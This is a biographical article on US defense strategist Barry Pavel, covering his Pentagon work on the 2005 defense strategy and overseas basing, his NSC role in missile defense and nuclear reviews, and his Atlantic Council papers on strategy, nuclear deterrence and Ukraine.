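# Barry Pavel: a career in US defense strategy at the Pentagon, the White House, the Atlantic Council and RAND

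## Who is Barry Pavel, and what did Pavel do at the Pentagon?

Barry Pavel is an American defense strategist. He worked in the Pentagon's policy office from October 1993 to October 2008, then served Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama on the National Security Council staff at the White House until July 2010. He later directed the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2022 he moved to RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, to head its National Security Research Division. While there, he was first author on two publications about artificial intelligence and the balance of power between nations.

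The fullest account of Pavel's years in government is a biography on the website of the Atlantic Council, which employed him and so had an interest in presenting his career favorably. Pentagon documents and press reports from the time confirm parts of it, though they more often show him working on a subject than leading the work.

According to the biography, Pavel spent "almost eighteen years" in the policy office, but its dates give only fifteen years before the move to the White House, or sixteen years and nine months including the White House job. Earlier government work, for which it gives no dates, may account for the difference. The biography also reads as if Pavel belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, for the whole period, though officials normally reach that rank after years in lower grades.

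Pavel comes from Philadelphia and studied applied mathematics and economics at Brown University. His first defense job was at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does studies for the Pentagon. He specialized in force planning, working out how many divisions, ships and squadrons a strategy needs, and coauthored several of the institute's reports. He then earned two master's degrees from Princeton, in security studies and international relations. According to the Atlantic Council, he also worked with the defense adviser at the US Mission to NATO and consulted for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science.

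### From strategy to budgets

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, a civilian office, writes defense strategy and advises the Secretary of Defense. At a *Public Hearing* (2005) of the Overseas Basing Commission, which Congress created to review American bases abroad, the chairman said the under secretary was responsible for defense planning guidance and forces policy, the department's foreign relations, and its part in policymaking across the government.

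Strategy shapes the defense budget in steps. The President's National Security Strategy sets out broad aims. The Pentagon turns these into a defense strategy and tests its forces against it. In Pavel's time, it did this mainly through the Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR), a study Congress required every four years. The Secretary of Defense then issues the classified Defense Planning Guidance, which sets out what the armed services must plan and budget for, and each service draws up a multi-year program of units and purchases to match. If the strategy requires troops who can move anywhere quickly, the Air Force's program should include enough transport aircraft to carry them.

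According to his Atlantic Council biography, Pavel worked on every one of these steps except the last, which the services carry out. Under President Clinton he contributed to the National Security Strategies and to the first QDR, in 1997. He led work on the Defense Planning Guidance, and he also led the Pentagon's planning for NATO's first expansion after the Cold War, which brought in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. The biography is the only source for those two claims of leadership. Under Bush he became principal director for strategy and, according to the Atlantic Council, took "a leading role" in the 2001 QDR, the realignment of US forces overseas and the 2005 National Defense Strategy. He also worked on how to deter terrorist networks and regional nuclear powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and on the Unified Command Plan, which divides the world among American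 commanders.

In *Strategic Competition and Resistance in the 21st Century* (2007), Nathan Freier explains how the 2005 strategy came about. He was an Army officer in the policy office and made up the first writing team with D. Burgess Laird. Freier credits himself and Laird with the ideas, and names three officials who directed the strategy to completion: Pavel, Deputy Assistant Secretary Andy Hoehn and Ryan Henry, the policy office's second-ranking official. That broadly fits "a leading role", though Pavel was supervising other people's concepts.

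The concepts were a sorting of threats into four kinds, which the Pentagon put on a chart that officials came to know as the "quad chart". Freier reproduces a version from spring 2004 with these ratings:

| Challenge | Typical form | Likelihood | US vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Terrorism, insurgency | Very high | Moderate |
| Catastrophic | Attack with weapons of mass destruction, or with similar effects | Moderate and rising | Unacceptable |
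| Traditional | War against another state's regular forces | Falling | Low |
| Disruptive | A rival's breakthrough in technology | Low, but growing with time | Unknown |

Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld had ordered the new strategy because events had made the one in the 2001 QDR outdated, so Pavel was helping to replace a document he had helped to write. The drafters expected the United States to suffer more from many small irregular conflicts than from defeat by a major power. Freier concedes to critics that the new strategy emphasized concepts and gave little detail, and says its main effect was to change how the Pentagon talked and thought about threats. The four labels spread widely, but the low rating for war between states did not last, and the 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia first.

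### Moving the bases

The realignment of forces overseas is the best publicly documented part of Pavel's work at the Pentagon. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Futures and Implications for US Basing* (2005), it grew out of the 2001 QDR, which had pointed to a need for more flexible basing abroad. In March 2005 the American Forces Press Service (2005), the Pentagon's news agency, interviewed Pavel about it as the department's director of strategy on global posture. "Posture" refers to where forces, bases and access agreements are.

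Pavel argued that the United States had concentrated its troops in Europe and northeast Asia during the Cold War because it expected to fight there, and that some units prepared for one country or even one mission. After September 11, the Pentagon no longer thought it could predict where it would fight. "We don't know where we are going to be attacked," he said. He therefore considered troops who could fight in only one country a luxury, and wanted the United States to gain access to many places and keep every unit free to leave. North Korea had just announced that it had nuclear weapons, which Pavel took as another reason for the plan, even though the plan would take troops out of South Korea.

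Under Secretary Douglas Feith had made the same case to the Overseas Basing Commission two weeks earlier. Since the Cold War, the United States had kept about 100,000 troops in Europe and 100,000 in Asia. Feith testified that this figure had become "something of a totem" for allies, and that they ought to look at what American forces could do and how fast they could arrive. He also stressed legal agreements. Pakistan had opened its facilities for the war in Afghanistan in 2001, but no agreement allowed the United States to pay for the support, and the United States ran up hundreds of millions of dollars in unpaid bills.

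The plan had three tiers of bases. Large main operating bases such as Ramstein in Germany would remain, with families, schools and shops. Forward operating sites would be sparser, and troops would rotate through them without their families. Host countries would look after the cooperative security locations, and US forces would come only for exercises or in a crisis.

Bush (2004) announced the plan on August 16, 2004. Over ten years, 60,000 to 70,000 uniformed personnel would come home, along with about 100,000 family members and civilian employees. According to *U.S. Military Overseas Basing*, a January 2006 Congressional Research Service report, Europe would lose roughly 40,000 of about 105,600 troops and South Korea nearly 12,500 of about 32,700, and the number of installations abroad would fall from 850 to 550.

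Senator John Kerry, Bush's opponent in that year's election, attacked the plan within days. PBS's *President Bush and Senator Kerry Raise Defense and Economy Issues* shows that Kerry objected partly to the timing, because the moves would not begin until 2006 and so could not help troops already under strain. The Overseas Basing Commission supported the realignment but had broader objections. Its chairman, Cornella (2005), called it "important to our nation and necessary" in *Statement of the Honorable Al Cornella*, but faulted its timing and synchronization. The Commission doubted that the military had enough aircraft and ships to rush troops from the United States to a distant crisis. It feared for families if units came home before their new bases had housing and schools, and for the Army if it had to relocate during two wars. It estimated the cost at $20 billion, while the Pentagon had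 budgeted $4 billion. It also thought the Pentagon was acting in the wrong order, since the next QDR, a new round of domestic base closures and a study of transport needs were all unfinished.

Ryan Henry, answering for the Pentagon, argued that flexibility was the strategy because nobody could predict where forces would have to go. The Pentagon had given 45 briefings to members of Congress and their staffs and had visited more than 20 countries. The posture review was supposed to inform the QDR and the other studies, which would deal with transport. Henry also said the Commission's cost figures included items that other programs already covered.

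The last answer was weak because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, there was no sign that the Pentagon had proposed more money for those other programs. The planners had a better case on the order of work than their critics could see. According to Freier, the new defense strategy was largely complete in January 2004, seven months before Bush's announcement, so Pavel's office did have a strategy to plan from, but outsiders could not read it until March 2005. Pete Taylor, a retired general and member of the Commission, admitted in Government Executive's *Concerns linger about plan to bring overseas-based troops home* (2005) that the Commission lacked the time and resources to say conclusively whether the plan was right or wrong.

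An early test went badly in July 2005, when Uzbekistan gave the United States 180 days to leave the air base at Karshi-Khanabad, a hub for the war in Afghanistan and a model for the lightest kind of site. The last troops left that November. Small sites cost little to set up, but the host country can easily close them. Romania, however, signed an agreement that December to host about 1,500 US personnel.

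The largest part of the plan, cutting the Army in Europe from 62,000 soldiers to 24,000 by the end of 2008, stalled in November 2007, when Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, froze the reduction at about 40,000. Two generals had advised the freeze, partly because of housing and moving costs, according to UPI's *U.S. stops European troop drawdown* (2007). This was close to what the Commission had feared. In *Force Structure* (July 2009), the GAO, Congress's audit office, still described the realignment as under way. It also recorded the Pentagon's concession that its construction figures did not capture the full cost.

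The Obama administration eventually removed two of the four Army brigades in Europe. The U.S. Army's *Force changes in Europe to preserve strategic edge* set out a plan in 2012 to inactivate them by fiscal 2014 and reduce the total American presence there to 68,000. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration sent another 20,000 troops, according to *Aligning global military posture with US interests* (2025) from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a smaller presence abroad. Pavel had been right that planners could not know where troops would next be needed, and the need arose in the region the plan had cut most.

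Pavel's share in this is hard to measure. The 2005 job title supports the Atlantic Council's wording. But Feith told the Commission that the effort cut across the whole department, Rumsfeld made the decisions, and Henry defended them in public most often, including in the *Statement to the House Armed Services Committee* by Henry, Grone and Sullivan (2006).

### Planning for shocks

The Atlantic Council lists a method of long-range planning based on trends and "strategic shocks" among Pavel's areas of work. Even if the Pentagon could not predict where it would fight, it could study what kinds of events would upset its plans.

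*Known Unknowns* (Freier, 2008) gives the clearest definition of a shock. It is an event that the Pentagon has not prepared for and that forces it to change its strategy, spending and missions. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a surprise but not a shock, because the United States had long planned for tanks crossing a border and knew how to respond. The attacks of September 11 were a shock, even though some people had predicted them. Freier argues that planners overlook such events because senior leaders already have enough known problems and distrust anything that looks like speculation, so forecasts tend to assume that present trends will continue unchanged.

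The remedy is based on the idea that most shocks grow out of long trends. Analysts follow trends in fields the Pentagon usually ignores, such as demographics, economics and climate, and ask where each might end or suddenly break. They then ask what the military would have to do if that happened, and whether some cheap preparation now would help. In September 2007, a year before the banking crisis, the trade news service Inside Defense reported that the examples under study included a nuclear attack on a major Western city and a financial collapse leading to a global depression.

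Pavel probably contributed at the start of the project. Sherman (2009), in *QDR to Consider 'Powerful Trends' With Potential to Produce Security 'Shocks'*, dates it to June 2006, and Pavel left the strategy job that November. By 2007 Thomas Mahnken, the deputy assistant secretary for policy planning, was leading it. The Atlantic Council does not claim that Pavel led it. Pavel was at the White House by April 2009, when Gates approved terms for the 2010 QDR that took up the same approach.

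### Special operations and cyber deterrence

In his last Pentagon post, Pavel was chief of staff and principal deputy to Michael Vickers, the assistant secretary responsible for special operations, low-intensity conflict and what the Pentagon called "interdependent capabilities". Vickers, a former Special Forces soldier and CIA officer, took office in July 2007. Pavel also received a Presidential Rank Award, an honor for senior career officials, in 2007. The Atlantic Council says the award was for his career as a whole.

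The office covered much more than special operations. The Department of Defense's *Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* lists nuclear and conventional strike, missile defense, space and information capabilities among the office's responsibilities, and ranks the assistant secretary third in oversight of all warfighting capabilities, after the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. Pavel worked mainly on the strategic side, and his work included what the Atlantic Council calls "the first Defense Department cyber deterrence strategy".

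A cyber deterrence strategy has to persuade attackers that breaking into American networks will bring punishment or gain them nothing, which is difficult when the victim may not know who attacked. No public document shows what the Pentagon's strategy contained, and the claim that it was the first rests on the biography alone. In *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks*, a chapter in a National Defense University book from the same period, Kugler found that the government had no "well-developed or publicly articulated strategy" for deterring such attacks. A classified paper could still have existed, but if so, it had not become a policy that outside specialists or the attackers it was meant to deter could recognize.

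## What did Pavel do on the National Security Council staff?

Pavel moved to the White House in October 2008, a month before Barack Obama won the presidential election, as special assistant to the President and senior director for defense policy and strategy. He stayed until July 2010. The National Security Council (NSC) is where the President, Vice President and cabinet secretaries settle foreign and defense policy. Its staff prepares for those decisions, mostly by getting departments with different interests to agree, or at least to state clearly where they disagree.

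Obama set out the procedure in *Organization of the National Security Council System*, a directive of February 13, 2009. Most issues start in an interagency policy committee, where assistant secretaries and experts from the departments work out options. Issues they cannot settle go to a committee of deputy secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. Senior directors chair many of the policy committees but have little formal power. According to *The National Security Policy Process*, a National Defense University guide by Whittaker, Brown and colleagues (2011), these committees can decide only by consensus, so the chair cannot decide alone or break a tie. A senior director's influence comes from setting the agenda, wording the papers and choosing which disputes to send up.

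Obama's rules probably gave Pavel more of that influence. Whittaker and colleagues show that under Bush, the Pentagon chaired the committee on defense strategy and force structure. Obama's directive put the NSC staff in charge of the new committees, though it allowed co-chairs, and the administration had published no list of the committees by 2011. Bush preferred papers with a single recommendation that his advisers had already agreed on, while Obama wanted papers with several options and the arguments for and against each.

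Pavel could work for both presidents because the staff mixes political appointees with military officers and career officials on loan from the departments. Career officials do not have to leave when a new President takes office, and the new President needs people who know the current work. Obama also kept Gates as Secretary of Defense and General Douglas Lute as White House coordinator for the wars. A CIA analyst who was on loan to Lute's office from 2007 to 2009, and who wrote about the job in the CIA's *Lessons for Intel Support*, also stayed through the transition.

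Six days after the election, Pavel's directorate had transition memos ready. *Nuclear Posture Review/New Triad* (Smith 2008) was about nuclear policy. *Defense Transformation and Global Defense Realignment* (Cordray 2008) was partly about the overseas basing plan that Pavel had worked on at the Pentagon.

The best description of Pavel's job written while he held it is a Princeton notice for a public lecture, *Pavel, military strategist, to discuss "Military Force Planning and Decision Making"* (2010). According to the notice, he oversaw analyses of strategy, forces and long-range plans, and assisted with counterterrorism strategy and with policy on special operations, strategic and conventional forces. According to the Atlantic Council's later biography, he led much more than the notice describes.

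### How a study directive works

A Presidential Study Directive is a presidential order that starts a policy review across departments. The first, *Organizing for Homeland Security and Counterterrorism*, was outside Pavel's field, but its full text is public and shows the procedure. In the directive, dated February 23, 2009, Obama told the homeland security adviser to review how the White House handled terrorism and disasters. He listed four questions, ordered consultations with Congress, local authorities and outside experts, and asked for findings within 60 days so that he could make a final decision.

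The White House (2009) announced on May 26, 92 days after the order, Obama's decision to merge the NSC staff with the separate homeland security staff. To put such a decision on formal record, a President issues a second kind of document, a Presidential Policy Directive.

According to the Atlantic Council, Pavel led the development of five of Obama's first eight study directives. Its biography of him does not name them, but they may be identifiable from *Presidential Study Directives* (2011), a list by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. Three of the eight dealt with homeland security, global development and export controls, which are far from defense strategy. Two others concerned space, one the nuclear review and one the QDR. Aftergood could not identify the subject of number five. If it was also a defense matter, it and the previous four could be the five that Pavel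 led.

Developing a directive means drafting its questions and deadlines and getting the departments to accept them, but not running the review that follows. The questions matter because an option nobody has been asked to study is unlikely to reach the President. Obama's directive for the QDR also came late. It is dated July 30, 2009, three months after Gates had approved the Pentagon's own terms for the study.

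### Overseeing the Pentagon's reviews

The QDR was one of four reviews under way in 2009. The others were the Nuclear Posture Review, which covered the purpose and size of the nuclear arsenal, and reviews of missile defense and military space. The Pentagon led the work. Diehl explains in *U.S. Nuclear Posture Reviews* that Congress had required by law that the Defense Department lead the nuclear review.

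The Atlantic Council says Pavel led the NSC's "oversight" of all four. This would have meant keeping them consistent with one another and with the President's aims, and giving other departments a say in documents the Pentagon might otherwise have written alone. Loukianova says the Pentagon promised a "whole of government" approach to the nuclear review.

According to the biography, Pavel also oversaw "all presidential decisions on nuclear policy and posture" and the September 2009 decision on European missile defense. Since a staff member cannot oversee a President's decisions, this can only sensibly mean that he managed the papers and meetings that led up to them.

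### The missile defense decision

The Bush administration had proposed in 2007 to defend against Iranian long-range missiles with ten interceptors in Poland, a radar in the Czech Republic and another radar closer to Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe* (2010), the system was to be complete by 2013 and cost at least $4 billion. Poland and the Czech Republic signed agreements in the summer of 2008, but neither parliament ratified them, and Congress would not pay for construction until they did. About $618 million remained unspent when Obama took office.

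Michèle Flournoy, Obama's nominee to run the Pentagon's policy office, told the Senate in January 2009 that the administration would review the plan, which Russia strongly opposed, and would take relations with Russia into account. By June the missile defense review had begun, and a delegation went to Brussels to consult the allies. A leaked cable, the U.S. Mission to NATO's *ASD Nacht-Led Team Consults with NATO Allies on Missile Defense* (2009), lists "the NSC's Barry Pavel" among its members. The cable is the clearest independent evidence of Pavel's part in the decision.

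Michael Nacht, an assistant secretary of defense, led the delegation and told the allies that Obama had not decided anything and that the choice would depend on the Iranian threat, cost and how well the technology worked. The Turkish ambassador pointed out that two-thirds of Turkey lay outside the area the Bush system would protect. The Dutch ambassador asked whether the plans were driven by Iran or by cooperation with Russia, and Nacht answered that no agreement with Russia would weaken the American commitment to defend Europe. To show that Russia had nothing to fear from the European site, Nacht said it might stop "a couple of Iranian missiles", which also showed how little it could do against a large attack.

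The Pentagon had begun to worry about a large missile attack. Intelligence analysts had earlier judged that Iran might test an intercontinental missile by 2015 if it had substantial foreign help. By 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service, Gates had concluded that Iran was concentrating on short- and medium-range missiles and had made no progress on a long-range one. Iran had also shown that it could launch several missiles at once, and ten interceptors could not stop many. James Jones, the national security adviser, told The Washington Times (2009) that Iran was further along than expected with medium-range missiles able to reach Western Europe.

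Gates and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a different system, and Obama approved it, according to the White House's *The Phased Adaptive Approach for Missile Defense in Europe* (2009), issued on September 17. It relied mainly on the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), a smaller interceptor that Navy ships already carried, and would grow in four phases:

| Phase | Planned date | Main equipment | Iranian missiles it should stop |
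|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | Existing interceptors, mainly on ships, and a forward sensor | Short and medium range |
| 2 | 2015 | Improved SM-3s at sea and on land | Short and medium range |
| 3 | 2018 | More capable SM-3s at sea and on land | Medium and intermediate range |
| 4 | 2020 | A further SM-3 upgrade | Intercontinental |

Most European governments welcomed the change, including those of Germany, France and Britain. Opinion in Poland and the Czech Republic was divided. Their leaders publicly played it down, but politicians there had defended an unpopular project for Washington's sake and had gained nothing from it. Some Polish tabloids wrote of "betrayal". American critics accused Obama of appeasing Russia, being disloyal to two allies and ignoring the danger from Iran.

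The announcement went badly. Kingston Reif of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation supported the new plan and was "really shocked" that Republicans and some Democrats attacked it, but he sympathized with complaints about the hurried phone calls to Polish and Czech leaders the night before. Flournoy, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Under Secretary of Defense Flournoy Blames Leaks for Manner of Missile Defense Announcement* (2009), blamed leaks from the consultations abroad. Erroneous reports were spreading and Obama was ready to decide, so the administration moved quickly.

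Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, told an Atlantic Council audience that it was "simply not true" that Obama had shelved missile defense in Europe. Poland would still receive the battery of Patriot air-defense missiles that Bush had promised, with about 100 American troops, and could host SM-3s later.

The charge about Russia had some merit. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) thought the most immediate effect of the decision was to give negotiators more room in the nuclear arms talks with Moscow, where they needed a result before the existing treaty expired that December. But if Obama meant the change as a concession, it achieved little, because Russia soon objected to the new system too and tried to use it as a bargaining chip.

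The charge about Iran was weak for Iran's existing missiles, because the new plan dealt with those sooner, but stronger for missiles Iran might build later. In 2013, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel canceled the plan's fourth phase, the only one designed to stop intercontinental missiles, while adding 14 interceptors in Alaska against North Korea, the Arms Control Association reported. The land site in Poland, planned for 2018, opened in 2024.

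The extent of Pavel's role in this is unknown. The U.S. Mission to NATO recorded answers from Nacht and two other American officials in Brussels, but nothing from Pavel. When officials returned to Europe in September to explain the decision, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was the NSC staff member with them, according to the host of an Atlantic Council briefing call. Gates and the Joint Chiefs made the recommendation, and Obama made the decision. Pavel may well have coordinated the work between departments, but there is no public record of which option he preferred.

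### The nuclear review

In Prague in April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons and to keeping a deterrent for as long as such weapons existed. The Nuclear Posture Review, published a year later, had to turn both commitments into policy.

Its best-known change concerned countries without nuclear weapons. Earlier administrations had not ruled out answering a chemical or biological attack with a nuclear one. Obama promised not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear state that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complied with it, though he reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became more dangerous. The promise did not cover North Korea or, in the administration's view, Iran.

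The administration hoped that other members of the treaty would accept stricter rules in return, such as wider inspections for every country with nuclear energy. James Miller, Flournoy's deputy, told a House committee that these members had complained that the American posture made it harder for them to accept such rules. The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* quotes this testimony and judges the review transitional rather than transformational.

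The Obama administration ruled out new nuclear warheads and treated nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons as the most urgent dangers. But it kept the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and it stopped short of declaring that nuclear weapons existed only to deter nuclear attack.

Smith's transition memo confirms that Pavel's directorate covered nuclear policy. Gary Samore, Obama's White House coordinator for arms control, also worked on the subject and spoke publicly of how "we crafted" the document with foreign audiences in mind.

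### Strategy and space

Pavel's work on the May 2010 National Security Strategy is better documented. The Atlantic Council calls him a key contributor, and the Princeton notice, written two months before the strategy was published, says he oversaw the defense part. In the strategy, Obama treated economic recovery at home as the basis of American power and defined the enemy as al-Qaeda and its affiliates instead of terrorism in general.

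The National Security Priorities Review is far more obscure. The biography calls Pavel its "initiator and architect" and says it was the NSC's first such review, but does not say what it covered or whether it changed anything.

Obama announced the National Space Policy on June 28, 2010. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2010), the policy aimed to renew American leadership and keep space stable for peaceful use by all nations. It also allowed the United States to consider arms control in space again, which Bush had resisted, if other countries' compliance could be verified.

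Accounts of who led the work differ. When the Atlantic Council hired Pavel in 2011, it said he had "led the development" of the policy. The later biography says he "co-led" it. The trade press instead credited Peter Marquez, the NSC's director of space policy. SpacePolicyOnline's *National Security Council Gets New Space Policy Guru* says Marquez "spearheaded interagency consensus-building", and The Space Review also named him as the leader.

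The versions may be compatible. A director ranks below a senior director, so Marquez could have done the daily negotiating under Pavel's supervision. The White House science office and the NSC coordinated space policy together, which might explain the "co-". But the people who covered space policy professionally associated the document with Marquez.

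## What did Pavel build and argue at the Atlantic Council?

The Atlantic Council hired Pavel in 2011, the year after he left the White House, to run and expand its International Security Program. The Council was founded in 1961 and has traditionally focused on NATO. It had just announced a center in honor of Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Presidents Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush (Harmala, 2011, *Atlantic Council Launches Brent Scowcroft Center on International Security*). James Jones, who had held the same job under Obama while Pavel was on the NSC staff, became the center's founding chairman, and the Council set out to raise money for it.

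Pavel also became the first holder of a chair in memory of Arnold Kanter, who had held Pavel's White House job under George H. W. Bush. Frederick Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president, said in its announcement that a career official who had worked across administrations would bring bipartisanship to the center. The center opened on September 21, 2012, four months later than planned, with Pavel as director. Harmala (2012) reports in *Atlantic Council Inaugurates Brent Scowcroft Center on International Security* that Scowcroft hoped it would anticipate "strategic shocks", the subject of the Pentagon project that Pavel had probably helped to start.

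In November 2016, Pavel and the head of the Latin America center became the Council's first two senior vice presidents, which gave them a say in the work of the whole organization, according to the Atlantic Council (2016). Pavel's center was still called the Brent Scowcroft Center on International Security in November 2017, when Burrows (2017) wrote *Western Options in a Multipolar World* for it. It was called the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security by March 2019, when one of its fellows gave Congress a biography (U.S. House of Representatives, *Mr. Ian Brzezinski*, 2019).

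Matthew Kroenig, Pavel's deputy, took charge of a merged foresight and strategy team in August 2021, according to the Atlantic Council's *Announcement to advance Scowcroft’s legacy as a national security strategist* (2021). He now leads the whole center. According to *Matthew Kroenig*, a biography on the website of EXIM, the US export credit agency, the center has more than fifty resident staff and runs programs on the Indo-Pacific, transatlantic security, defense and biodefense. Pavel is still a distinguished fellow there.

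A think tank has no authority over the government, so it works by persuading people who do. Its staff write reports that officials can draw on, hold meetings where officials and experts exchange views, and comment in the press. In October 2014, for example, Pavel moderated a discussion of America's promise to defend its East Asian allies, with former deputy secretary of state Richard Armitage on the panel, according to the Atlantic Council. People also move between think tanks and government. Chuck Hagel was chairman of the Council when the Scowcroft Center opened and became Secretary of Defense five months later. Ellen Tauscher, who had defended Obama's missile defense decision before a Council audience, became a co-chair of the center after leaving the State Department. These connections get a center's ideas heard, but they also make it very hard to tell whether an official acted on one.

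### *Dynamic Stability*

Pavel's early papers were mostly about alliances. In a 2012 brief for the Atlantic Council, he and his deputy at the time, Jeff Lightfoot, argued that Europe would have to take on more of its own defense as the United States turned to Asia. His most ambitious paper, *Dynamic Stability* (Pavel, Engelke and Ward, 2015), set out a US strategy spanning several decades. It was published on April 22, 2015, as the first in a series of strategy papers that he edited.

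They start from two shifts in power. The first is from the West to Asia and the global South, and they cite a forecast that Asia's share of the world economy would double from 26 percent in 2011 to 52 percent in 2050. The second is from governments to everyone else, as cheap computing, 3D printing, drones and biotechnology give individuals and small groups abilities that only states and large companies used to have. They use the Islamic State's use of Twitter as an example of how badly this could turn out, and they also worry about biological accidents as more people experiment with biotechnology. They call the result a "Westphalian-Plus" world, after the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which conventionally marks the start of a system of sovereign states. States still matter in this world, but they have to deal with powerful individuals and groups as well as with each other.

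Since 1945 the United States had mainly sought stability in important regions. Pavel and his coauthors thought it should keep that aim but stop resisting every change, and use the changes that suited it. An open society with strong companies and universities, they reasoned, gains more than its rivals do when individuals become more powerful. They gave strategists four guidelines:

- Adjust international rules and institutions as power shifts, before they break.
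- Deal with foreign publics and private groups as seriously as with foreign ministries. They called this "streetcraft".
- Build coalitions that include cities, companies and foundations. Private firms owned 80 to 90 percent of the infrastructure of the internet, so governments could not protect it alone.
- Become quicker to respond, better at recovering from shocks, and more open about intentions.

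Their best example of the first guideline is China's request for more votes at the International Monetary Fund to match the size of its economy. The United States did not deliver the reform, so China set up its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. In March 2015 Washington tried to keep its allies out of the bank and publicly failed. A smaller concession earlier might have kept China inside the existing system.

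But the authors also accept Henry Kissinger's view that Russia and China see world order fundamentally differently from the United States, and they say that adjustment works only among countries that accept the basic premise of the system. If so, the guideline is least useful for dealing with Russia and China, where it matters most. The authors call the choice between adjusting and standing firm the difficult part, but they offer little guidance on how to make it.

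James Dobbins, a former diplomat then at RAND, objected at the launch that all the main premises of the diagnosis were exaggerated, according to the Atlantic Council's *Defining US Strategy for a World in Transition*. He argued that electricity, telephones and the combustion engine had changed life more than computers had. He also said that American power had declined only relative to China, and that states were "doing just fine" in Europe, South America and Asia. When Pavel asked whether the world was more dangerous than thirty, fifty or a hundred years earlier, Dobbins replied that he could remember hiding under his school desk during nuclear drills.

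Dobbins was mostly right about states. China and Russia became the dominant dangers in American strategy, and Pavel's own articles from 2021 on are largely about them. The paper's forecast that Asian countries together would outspend the United States on defense by about 2021 also failed. Its advice about recovering from shocks holds up better. The paper used the 2014 Ebola outbreak to show that the government was badly organized for a fast-moving crisis that crossed departments and borders, and COVID-19 arrived five years later. Dobbins had said that most academics expected conflict to keep declining, an expectation that looked much worse after Russia invaded Ukraine.

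### Surprises and new weapons

Pavel returned to the subject of shocks in April 2021 with Ronald Marks, a former CIA official. US intelligence agencies had just published their annual list of threats, which put China first, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the Atlantic Council's *FastTake* (2021), Pavel and Marks praised the attention to technology but complained that everything on the list was common knowledge in Washington. They wanted each edition to include informed speculation about how the United States might be surprised. For instance, China might successfully challenge the dollar with a digital currency, or the internet might split into national networks with no common standards.

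The agencies could fairly answer that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2021) covers the most direct and serious threats of the coming year, and that they publish long-range forecasts separately. Pavel and Marks knew this and argued that surprises also happen within a year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ten months later was one, but the agencies had not overlooked Russia, which was second on their list. It is not clear that speculating about less familiar dangers would have helped.

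In Defense One's *New Tech Will Erode Nuclear Deterrence. The US Must Adapt* (November 2021), Pavel and Christian Trotti, a colleague at the center, argued that new technology threatened all three parts of the US nuclear triad. The triad spreads nuclear weapons across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that no enemy could destroy them all at once and escape retaliation. Better radar might find stealth bombers. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might destroy land-based missiles before launch, and improved defenses might shoot down the survivors. Swarms of underwater drones, together with sensors in the sea and in space, might track the submarines. An enemy who combined these technologies with a cyberattack on American command systems might be able to strike first and escape retaliation.

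They recommended that the Pentagon keep modernizing the triad, because its three parts would not become vulnerable at the same time. They also wanted it to replace the Nuclear Posture Review, which Pavel knew from the White House, with a broader study that treated nuclear weapons, missile defense, cyber weapons and space systems together.

The research firm NSI (2021) was less alarmed in a paper published the same month, concluding that new technologies put pressure on nuclear stability but do not overturn it, and that many of their uses were still only planned. The disagreement depends mostly on whether submarines can stay hidden. If some can, an attacker has to expect retaliation even after destroying every bomber and land-based missile. Pavel and Trotti described a trend toward more transparent oceans but gave no evidence that anyone could reliably find a submarine, and their example of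 advanced radar was a prototype that a Chinese defense company claimed to have built. They admitted that no country yet had the ability they feared. But missile defense and cyberattacks already affect nuclear planning, so their case for a broader review does not depend on the worst version of the threat. The Pentagon published another Nuclear Posture Review in 2022, together with its defense strategy but still under the old name.

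Three months later, Pavel and Trotti (2022), in *How the U.S. Can Deter Chinese Aggression into the Next Decade*, made a more practical proposal. They wanted the United States, which was used to competing with a few expensive and sophisticated weapons, to compete on cost with large numbers of cheap, expendable, networked systems such as drone swarms. The war in Ukraine, which began that month, soon gave this argument far more support than theory could.

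### Two proposals on Ukraine

In March 2022 Pavel and Philip Breedlove, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe, proposed an airlift of food and medicine to Lviv in western Ukraine in Defense One's *It’s Time for a Protected Humanitarian Airlift into Lviv* (2022). NATO governments had ruled out a no-fly zone over the whole country because enforcing one could mean shooting down Russian aircraft. Pavel and Breedlove suggested a smaller operation in which a coalition, invited by Ukraine, would tell Russia about the flights, perhaps let the Red Cross inspect the cargo, and send fighters to escort the transport planes. They argued that the airlift would save lives and show commitment to Ukraine, and that Russia, already overstretched, did not want a war with NATO.

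Their precedent was Georgia in 2008, when the United States flew and shipped in more than $30 million of aid after Russia invaded. Some observers think the operation helped keep Russian troops out of the capital. But the United States waited for a ceasefire before starting it, as Pavel and Breedlove write, and there was no ceasefire in Ukraine.

They conceded that their plan was riskier than anything the West was doing, but did not say what the escorts should do if Russia attacked. The German Marshall Fund's *Can a No-Fly Zone for Ukraine Be Scalable?* raises the question of how NATO would respond if Russia shot down a member's aircraft. Escorts deter an attack only if their pilots are allowed to fight, but then a local incident could start the wider war that NATO was trying to avoid. Douglas Feith, the under secretary for whom Pavel had worked at the Pentagon, and John Hannah, another former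 Bush official, proposed a safer version. They wanted countries that Russia did not consider hostile to fly the aid in, without any military role, according to the Washington Examiner's *Even Putin wouldn’t dare block a humanitarian airlift*.

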